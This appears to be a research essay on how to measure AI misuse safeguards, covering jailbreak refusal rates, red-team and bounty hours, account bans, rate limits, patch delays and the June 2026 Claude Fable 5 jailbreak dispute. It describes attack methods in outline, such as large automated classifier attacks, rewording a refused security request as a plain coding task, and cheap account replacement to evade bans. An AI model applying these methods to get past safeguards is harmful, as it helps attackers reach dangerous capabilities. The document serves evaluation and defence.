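The model itself now refuses far more. OpenAI concentrated on the layers around the model for GPT-5.6 and on the model's own refusals for Astra. It later released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. These are the shares of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that each model refused with the other safeguards off:

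| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Severe-risk biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which guards against Astra having learned to recognise them but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. A fairer test would give the same attacker the same amount of time to develop new prompts against each model. Even so, the biology rows show that GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its classifiers, because its refusal training stopped almost none of these prompts.

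The GPT-5.6 results are less dated than they look, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in late September with the same set of safeguards it had described for the GPT-5.6 models. AISI had found jailbreaks in those safeguards in every round, though GPT-6 Sol itself refuses more than the earlier models did.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. Astra still answered about a sixth of the requests marked for refusal, although SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are. A red team that measures only the time to find a universal jailbreak would miss harmful requests that the model answers without one.

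All of these newer models lack public evidence from government experts. The red-team posts AISI had listed by 23 November 2026 include no test of the misuse safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Claude Fable. AISI's reported cyber tests of the Astra models in the autumn ran with the cyber safeguards off. AISI may well have tested the safeguards without publishing the results, but outsiders can only estimate how long its experts would need to break GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 by extrapolating from older systems.

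### Many hours without a success

Companies often report the total hours that red-teamers spent without finding a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours for a system that refused only 0.05% of production traffic. The technology site XOOMAR reports that, according to Anthropic, an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

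If each hour had the same, independent chance of success, the 3/*n* rule would apply to these totals. With no success in 1,700 hours, one could be 95% confident that the average time to a jailbreak was more than about 570 hours. For 1,000 hours, the limit would be about 330. Both limits are much longer than AISI's seven hours.

But hours from different people don't add up in this way. If 170 people spend ten hours each, the total is 1,700 hours, but the test still can't rule out an attacker who would succeed in the fifteenth hour. The total also counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. If only five of the 170 had the skills to succeed, then only 50 of those hours effectively tested the safeguards.

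The record of no full successes also depends on a demanding definition of success. A jailbreak that got detailed answers to six of the eight questions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would not count as a full success, though it might be very useful to an attacker. A long search with no full success is still good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break. But to compare this result with AISI's times, an outsider would need to know how many people took part, how long the most persistent of them worked, and how close the best attack came.

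### What extra access does to the hours

When AISI tested GPT-5.6, its experts could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels during testing. OpenAI gave the private red teams similar access through a special API that mirrors the product.

All of this shortens the search. In the earlier example of three independent layers, knowing which one blocked a request cut the search from about a million tries to about 300 at best. At one try per minute, that cuts the time from 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to five hours. The true effect of seeing the verdicts is surely much smaller, because experts don't guess at random and, as FAR.AI found, the public API already reveals part of this information. But work that takes experts hours with the verdicts visible could plausibly take days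 or weeks without them.

A tester who reads the monitor's reasoning learns why the system blocked a request, while a customer learns only that it did. The tester can then skip many attempts that would fail.

Exemption from bans matters most for attacks that need many attempts. In AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, an automated attack raised the average score on harmful questions from 0% to 25.5% against Anthropic's classifiers. This took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, not counting months of development. Against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, the attack reached 75.6% with about 800,000 queries, at a cost of about $210. AISI used accounts exempt from bans and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

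Human experts send far fewer requests, but the same bias applies. Their hours don't include the time an ordinary attacker would spend opening new accounts or keeping suspicious requests rare enough to avoid notice. Clymer and colleagues add a time penalty for each ban, which is one way to correct for this if the penalty is realistic.

For these reasons, the time testers need with grey-box access probably underestimates what an equally skilled attacker would need from outside. This is fine if the purpose is to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI wants its testers to probe weak points more systematically than a customer could, and the more access they have, the more they will find. But someone who wants to measure the protection needs to know how much the access helped.

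However, the extra access matters only for finding a jailbreak. Using one normally requires no special access, so anyone who obtained a copy, including someone who wanted to do harm, could try it on the public product until the company fixed it.

Short engagements bias the result in the other direction, because a small team can miss what a large public will find. Suppose ten experts work 40 hours a week for four weeks, or 1,600 hours. After launch, a million customers each spend one hour trying to break the safeguards. If each customer is only a hundredth as productive as an expert, they still put in the equivalent of 10,000 expert hours. They also try a much wider range of ideas than ten colleagues would think of, and they can continue for as long as the model is available, while the red team usually has to finish before launch.

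These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. Extra access helps most when the safeguards give attackers little information, while having many people try helps most when a jailbreak depends on an unusual idea. A team with full access for a month might therefore do better or worse than the public does in a year.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's zero and AISI's repeated success look contradictory, but the two tests had little in common besides the model:

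| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed templates | Experts who develop and revise their own attacks |
| Access | The ordinary API | Classifier labels, policy wording and the monitor's reasoning |
| Domain | Cyber, biological and three others | The reported jailbreaks are all cyber |
| What counted | Harmful answers to at least 75% of a domain's questions | Universal jailbreaks, some of which worked on long agentic tasks |
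| Date | July 2026 | Several rounds up to the system card of 9 July |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The choice of domain can't explain the disagreement, because FAR.AI tested cyber too and found nothing there either. The test dates may explain part of it. FAR.AI used the public API, so it probably tested a version in which OpenAI had already fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported. But AISI expected similar jailbreaks to remain, so the fixes are unlikely to be the whole reason.

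The type of attack probably matters more. FAR.AI's templates recombine mostly public techniques and never change in response to a refusal. OpenAI could have trained its classifiers on such techniques. AISI's experts could invent new ones, which FAR.AI could not have found by making more templates from the same techniques. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, and Franco's results for that model show how wide the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be.

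The results also depend on the success rate an attack must reach to be counted. Using the jailbreak from OpenAI's own search, the model solved 10% of CyberGym tasks before the fixes. An attack that worked on 10% of FAR.AI's questions would have failed at the first stage of the funnel and would not have appeared on the leaderboard.

Extra access must have made AISI's work faster, but it can't have created the weaknesses, because a customer with the same idea could have sent the same requests. Nobody outside can tell how much of the difference came from the access and how much from the experts. Settling this would require testing AISI's experts through the ordinary API and testing FAR.AI's templates after revising them using classifier verdicts. Neither test is in the public record. If the experts needed only hours through the ordinary API, the help they received in 2026 would hardly matter.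 OpenAI's stack would be much stronger against outsiders than the system card suggests if they needed weeks.

Until someone runs those tests, the most reasonable reading is that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted people who reuse published techniques but not specialists who had inside information. A capable criminal group falls between the two, with more skill and patience than template attacks require but less information than AISI had. FAR.AI reported a price that leaves out labour, and AISI reported hours that leave out API charges, so averaging the two figures wouldn't show what an attack would take for such a group.

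## Measuring bans, identity checks, rate limits and patching

FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak and AISI's expert hours both leave out what an attacker loses when a company closes their account. Most tests of safeguards leave this out too, because they score one prompt at a time. Suppose two services each give a harmful answer to 1% of attempts, but one closes an account after 20 blocked requests and the other never closes accounts. A test that counts harmful answers will score both at 1%, although the first service is much harder to attack.

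Bans depend on what an account has done before, rate limits on how much it has already sent that day, and patches on how long ago someone found the jailbreak. A tester can't see these effects with a single prompt, so they have to follow an attacker over time and measure how much time or money each harmful answer takes.

After its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, AISI concluded that defences that check one interaction at a time would struggle to stop it. It recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

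### A main evaluation and a ban evaluation

Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans separately from the other safeguards. If a developer kept banning its own red team, the testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and describes combining separate results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow an attacker.

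In the main evaluation, the red team attacks every safeguard except the bans. A time penalty replaces each ban, so the red team still has a reason to avoid behaviour that would get them banned.

The ban evaluation determines the length of the penalty in hours. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a working account after a ban, despite the identity checks. Some ways of getting one are illegal, so experts estimate their effect instead of testing them. Clymer and colleagues think a developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, and that existing studies may already contain the answer.

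Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Here is an invented example in which replacing an account takes six hours:

| Requests fulfilled | Hours of work | Bans so far | Hours including bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 | 32 |
| 30 | 18 | 5 | 48 |

Excluding time lost to bans, this tester seems to be getting faster, since the last ten requests took four hours. With that time included, they took 16 hours, longer than the previous ten. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to longer periods. The result is the main input to a model that estimates risk from effort.

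Running the ban evaluation first would make sense, although Clymer and colleagues don't specify an order. Testers who expect to lose one hour per ban will attack more recklessly than testers who expect to lose a week. If the developer discovers the true figure afterwards, it can correct the hours, but the testers will already have chosen their attacks based on the wrong figure.

### What bans add to the price

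The same idea works in dollars. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *b* the chance that it gets the account banned, *c* the price of an attempt and *A* the price of a replacement account. An attacker needs 1/*s* attempts per success on average. Each attempt costs *c*, plus an average of *Ab* for replacing accounts, so:

cost per success = (*Ab* + *c*)/*s*

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, 5% lead to a ban, an attempt costs 10 cents and an account costs $20. A success then takes 100 attempts on average, which cost $10, and five replacement accounts, which cost $100. The total is $110, compared with $10 if the company never bans anyone. (An attacker who starts without an account also has to buy the first one.)

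Bans add little to the cost per success if accounts are cheap. With these numbers, they at least double it only if an account costs $2 or more. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for phone verification, which is one part of an account's cost, in the year to July 2025. These were $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. If an account cost $0.26 in total, bans would raise the cost per success from $10 to $11.30. At $4.93, they would raise it to about $35.

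These prices come from an index of more than 500 online platforms. The university's announcement mentions social networks, shops and games but no AI services. Accounts for AI services may well cost more if they also require a payment card or an identity document. The advertised price can also be lower than the real cost, because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a verification advertised at 26 cents costs about $1.24 per success.

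FAR.AI's Adam Gleave thinks account bans are weak for now. He told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, even though Anthropic has moved to block accounts based there. This is an anecdote about a regional block, but it suggests that replacement accounts are cheap. Gleave would require a minimum deposit, which makes accounts more expensive to replace without checking users' identities. If a banned user lost a $100 deposit, the cost per success in the example would rise from $110 to $610.

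FAR.AI's formula for the price of a jailbreak has no term for bans, but one is easy to add. The formula multiplies the price per attempt, *c*, by everything else, so *c* can be replaced with *c* + *Ab*, where *A* is the price of an account and *b* is the average number of bans per attempt. Timm and colleagues spent at most about 9 cents per attempt on Grok 4.5. If xAI banned a $20 account once every 50 attempts, bans would add 40 cents per attempt. If Google never banned anyone, jailbreaking Grok would then cost more than jailbreaking Gemini, reversing their order on the leaderboard. I know of no evidence that the companies differ this much, but Timm and colleagues didn't include bans when they checked their ranking.

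### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that bans take effect at once, and that a new account is as good as the old one. It also treats the ban rate as fixed, although an attacker can influence it by choosing how to search:

| | Success per attempt | Ban per attempt | Cost without bans | Cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless search | 1% | 5% | $10 | $110 |
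| Cautious search | 0.5% | 0.5% | $20 | $40 |

The reckless search is cheaper than the cautious one only when accounts don't get banned. A red team whose accounts are exempt from bans will therefore use the reckless search. Adding the cost of bans to that search afterwards gives $110, but a real attacker could use the cautious search and pay $40.

Attempts stop being independent once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak works 80% of the time and the ban rate stays at 5%, each further answer costs about $1.40. Bans therefore make it expensive to find a universal jailbreak but do little to stop an attacker from using one, unless the company can detect successful jailbreaks as well as failed ones.

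Bans are much weaker when the company is slow to impose them. In the $110 example, an account lasts 20 attempts on average. If the user can make another 180 attempts before the company acts on what it has seen, the account lasts 200, and the cost per success falls to $20. A company that reviews its logs once a day could easily allow that many.

A new account may also be less useful than the old one, because a company that links it to the banned user can apply stricter policies that lower the chance of success. The company can also make each replacement harder to get. If replacements started at $20 and doubled in price after every ban, five would cost $620 instead of $100. For someone who can only use their own identity, a ban may be permanent, in which case the price of a new account can't measure its effect.

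### What outsiders have measured about accounts

There are very few outside measurements of bans or identity checks on AI services. No public study seems to have measured how many harmful requests it takes to lose an account with a leading AI company, or what it costs to replace one.

The nearest thing to a measured ban rate comes from *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E. Reddit posts from 2022 suggested that tens of warnings in as many minutes would reliably end an account. If "tens" means about 30, the ban rate was roughly 3% per warning. But people who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who keep theirs, and the system is four years old.

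Researchers have measured account controls on social media much more thoroughly. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe an experiment for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga. The team bought fake likes, comments and followers for its own test posts on seven platforms, identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which accounts still existed. It also compared the prices of fake accounts:

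| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. Price and removal rate measure different things. An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok but is far more likely to be removed, so an outsider who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that X has almost no protection.

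A similar experiment on AI services would need a timescale much shorter than five weeks, because someone who wants a few dozen answers could finish well within that time. Testers could open accounts with the company's permission, send a fixed sequence of harmful requests from each, and record how many requests and hours pass before the company bans it. They would use other accounts to send large numbers of harmless requests, to measure how often the company bans people by mistake.

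The precision of such a test depends on the number of bans. If 20 accounts make 400 attempts between them and each account ends up banned, the estimated ban rate is 5% per attempt, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Sending more requests from accounts that don't get banned would show that the rate is low, but not how low it is for other kinds of attack.

### Rate limits in days

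If an attacker needs *N* attempts and a rate limit allows each account *R* a day, the attack takes *N*/*R* days with one account. AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. At 1,000 a day per account, that would take about 660 days with one account, or under a week with 100. How much a rate limit protects a system therefore depends on how hard it is to hold many accounts at once.

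Bans add to the waiting time too. If replacing an account takes *w* days and the attacker uses one account at a time, the average time per success is:

days per success = 1/(*sR*) + *bw*/*s*

If the success and ban rates are the same as before, the limit is 50 attempts a day, and replacing an account takes two days, an attacker spends two days making attempts and ten days waiting for accounts to get one success. Doubling the rate limit would only reduce the total from twelve days to eleven.

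Rate limits hardly affect a skilled person who sends a few hundred carefully written prompts, or someone who already has a universal jailbreak and needs only a few answers a day.

Rate limits are the easiest of these controls to measure from outside because a tester can find them with harmless requests, although a company may apply lower limits to accounts it finds suspicious. Most tests treat rate limits as a nuisance, but *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents attack other AI systems, leaves them on and counts the errors they cause. It suggests that the more advanced agents can stay effective despite the limits. Testers should also record the elapsed time, because an error count doesn't show how many days an attack would take.

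### How long a reported jailbreak keeps working

Patching limits how much an attacker can get from each jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If every patch works, each jailbreak gives a novice three useful answers. A novice with 100 questions would then need 34 jailbreaks. If each took seven hours to find, finding them all would take 238 hours, compared with seven hours without patching.

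An ordinary red-team exercise would not measure this effect, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next daily patch. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test patching on many cases, the developer can make several variations of one jailbreak and give each to a different tester.

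The calculation of 238 hours probably overstates the effect of patches, because an attacker may be able to alter the old jailbreak in much less time than it took to find.

An outsider can measure patch delay by running the same jailbreak on the same requests before reporting it and at regular intervals afterwards. The number of repeats needed depends on how often the jailbreak worked before the report. If it worked 80% of the time, five failures in a row are strong evidence that something has changed. If it worked 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 failures in a row before the chance of seeing them with no change falls below 5%.

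The tester should also try the jailbreak from an account that has never used it, since the company may have restricted the tester's account without fixing the weakness. Testing variations that weren't reported would show whether the patch covers more than the exact wording in the report. Narrow fixes were a problem on social media, where TikTok removed fake activity from posts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had reported, while similar activity remained on posts they hadn't reported.

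*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated testing can detect changes in moderation that companies haven't announced. Its system, AI Watchman, regularly sends prompts on more than 400 social issues to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and tracks what they refuse. The same approach could track jailbreaks, but researchers would have to keep sending harmful requests for weeks.

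There is little evidence on how long companies take to patch jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks in 2023 and 2024 and could change their votes when one stopped working. A falling score may mean that a company fixed the jailbreak, but it may also mean that users lost interest. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This shows that the jailbreak had not been fixed in that model by the day of the test, but it doesn't show how long fixes usually take.

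Companies rarely help outsiders fill this gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, coordinate fixes and publish how long each model took to fix. It would know when each report arrived, so the company couldn't choose the date from which that time is measured.

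### Terms of service and legal risk

Testing account controls without permission usually means breaking the rules that the controls enforce. *SAFER* (2025) reproduces a usage policy that prohibits jailbreaking, creating several accounts to avoid detection, and using another account to get around a ban. A researcher who got banned on purpose and then measured how long it took to return would clearly violate that policy.

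Such rules already limit what researchers test. *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, left out 88 rules (18%) because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' policies prohibit. *BMMS* argues that this makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because they follow strict refusal rules most reliably. A study of account controls that skipped prohibited tests would have almost nothing to measure.

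Researchers also risk losing access to the systems they study. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws, and that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and tests of identity checks could break other laws.

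*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from moderation and suspension. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, has published a standard version of the legal protection for companies to adopt.

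The technical safe harbour would greatly help most safety research, but it would prevent the bans that this research needs to measure. A company could instead agree to let its normal systems ban the researchers, then restore their access after recording the result. The staff who review suspicious accounts shouldn't know which accounts are part of the test, or they may treat them differently.

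## Bounties, public jailbreaks and enforcement reports

Once a system is public, people whom no evaluator chose also provide evidence about its safeguards. Some attack it for prize money or fame, and the company catches some of those who misuse it. This evidence draws on many more people and ideas than a red team can, but it is harder to interpret because people who succeed may keep quiet and those who fail rarely say how long they tried.

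### The first Constitutional Classifiers tests

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 made a real attempt, defined as sending at least 15 requests and getting blocked at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered.

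None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports had answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, and the central estimate was 4,720 hours.

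The testers spent those hours on a system that few customers would have wanted, because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues also disqualified one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because a bug had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier flagged an answer. Excluding the report was fair in a test of classifiers, but an end-to-end test should count it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

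The researchers later replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts. With both classifiers on, 0.5% succeeded, compared with 14% with no classifiers and about 16% on a model with no refusal training either. Most prompts failed even without these safeguards, so the 0.5% figure does not mean that the classifiers stopped 99.5% of working attacks. Participants had probably changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

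In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would again have recorded no successes. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

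The 339 people Anthropic counted spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour bounty would find none about 44% of the time. The first test could therefore have failed and the second succeeded even if the two versions were equally strong.

The demonstration was also easier than a real attack. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a commercial product, Anthropic could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those users found.

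### The classifiers that followed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. Its main measure is the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, which answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
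| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| An activation classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the top system, in an average of 27 hours each. They found one for the next system, in 100 hours, and none for the other two.

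The result in the bottom row, for the production system, is based on a single jailbreak. If that system were no better than the one in the top row, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The production system is probably stronger, but this comparison alone is weak evidence for that.

The rules also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. Some participants with a partial jailbreak may have decided it wasn't worth reporting.

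Bounty participants sent the third system in the table 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who took part.

### How much effort a prize buys

The size of a prize limits how long a sensible person will search for a jailbreak. For someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, a $15,000 prize justifies up to 150 hours of work if success is certain, but only 15 hours if the chance of success is 10%. For a $35,000 prize, the limits are 350 and 35 hours. A criminal group that expects to make millions from a cyberattack could search for much longer. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to use or sell it rather than report it for a bounty.

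The meaning of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" therefore depends on the prize, the rules, and the participants' skill and persistence. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants knew how the system was built and usually got one retry after learning which answers had passed. Those rules made the test harder for the safeguards, although the modest prize made it easier.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues have a reasonable reply, at least for weapons that take many steps to make. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, the chance of getting all ten steps is about 0.6%. But the attacker may find a missing step in a textbook, or combine several partial jailbreaks. Willison's objection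 is stronger in cybersecurity, where one good answer may be enough to do damage.

Anthropic's current programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its openness. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. They would like a similar channel for biological and other jailbreaks, and note that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. An open programme makes reported jailbreaks more useful to outsiders, but if few people report any, the lack of payment may be the reason.

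### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or tool that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards weren't there. It also said that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing.

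Public claims of a jailbreak followed almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

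On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

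*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a different account. CNAS says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. It calls the order unprecedented.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

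### What each side had shown

Nothing that became public in June contradicted the bounty result, because neither Pliny nor Amazon's researchers had shown a method that removed the safeguards across a whole domain, which was the bounty's target. But a bounty for universal jailbreaks can't show how many narrow ones exist, and people found at least one within days. Anthropic's announcement doesn't state the prize or the number of participants, so it is hard to say how much the 1,000 hours add to the earlier totals.

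Pliny's screenshots are weak evidence about Fable 5 because the system passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer in a Fable 5 session may have come from the older model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It accepted that Pliny had got the model to continue despite its own refusals, but said that the separate classifiers still worked. An independent expert could check the claim about public information by putting the same requests to older models and comparing the answers.

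Amazon's researchers had better evidence. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's concerns, who said the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept. These are programs that demonstrate a flaw, and security teams often use them to understand and fix it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the findings. Kahn (2026) reports that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

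In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but accepted an ordinary coding request. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. This shows that the safeguards blocked a task but allowed a similar one when it was described differently. Moussouris had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, so she was not neutral, but she didn't work for Anthropic and had seen the findings.

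Anthropic responded by repeating the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker therefore gained nothing from these outputs that weaker models couldn't provide. Anthropic says it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak only got requests of this kind past them.

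That comparison is more persuasive about the outputs than about the technique. The researchers had chosen known and planted flaws, some of which may have been easy to find. A test on a target easy enough for Haiku 4.5 can't show whether the technique would also unlock the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. A better test would use targets on which Mythos 5 succeeds and weaker models fail, and measure how often the technique gets Fable 5 to succeed too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe a test of this kind. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

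The government's order shows how seriously officials took the finding, but neither the order nor the decision to lift it included a measurement that outsiders could check.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The bounty hours from before the launch and FAR.AI's biology results from July therefore describe a stricter system than the one in place since August.

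### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about whether the finding was serious, and Anthropic points out that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe this. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale with four criteria. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding might score like this:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
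|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low, because weaker models gave the same outputs |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | Probably low, though the published tests were narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skilled work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Mixed, since the request was simple but the later steps were manual |
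| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | High, because it was simple and then widely reported |

The table suggests why the two sides could disagree about the same report. Someone who cares most about how easy a jailbreak is to find and use would worry about this one, while Anthropic stressed how little it provided.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's early July draft as a scoring model for discussions between companies and governments. The rule for combining the scores matters a great deal for that purpose. Suppose each of the four criteria gets 0 to 3 points and the total decides the response. A jailbreak that anyone can use but that provides nothing new scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. One that gives experts a large advantage on many tasks, but is hard to find and use, scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. Both total 6, although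 the second is surely the one to fix first. A better rule would give little weight to the last two criteria when the capability gain is close to zero.

Outsiders can measure some of this themselves. They can estimate capability gain by giving the same tasks to weaker models, as Anthropic did. They should also check whether the jailbreak makes the model less capable, as OpenAI did on CyberGym. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two attacks on an older system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

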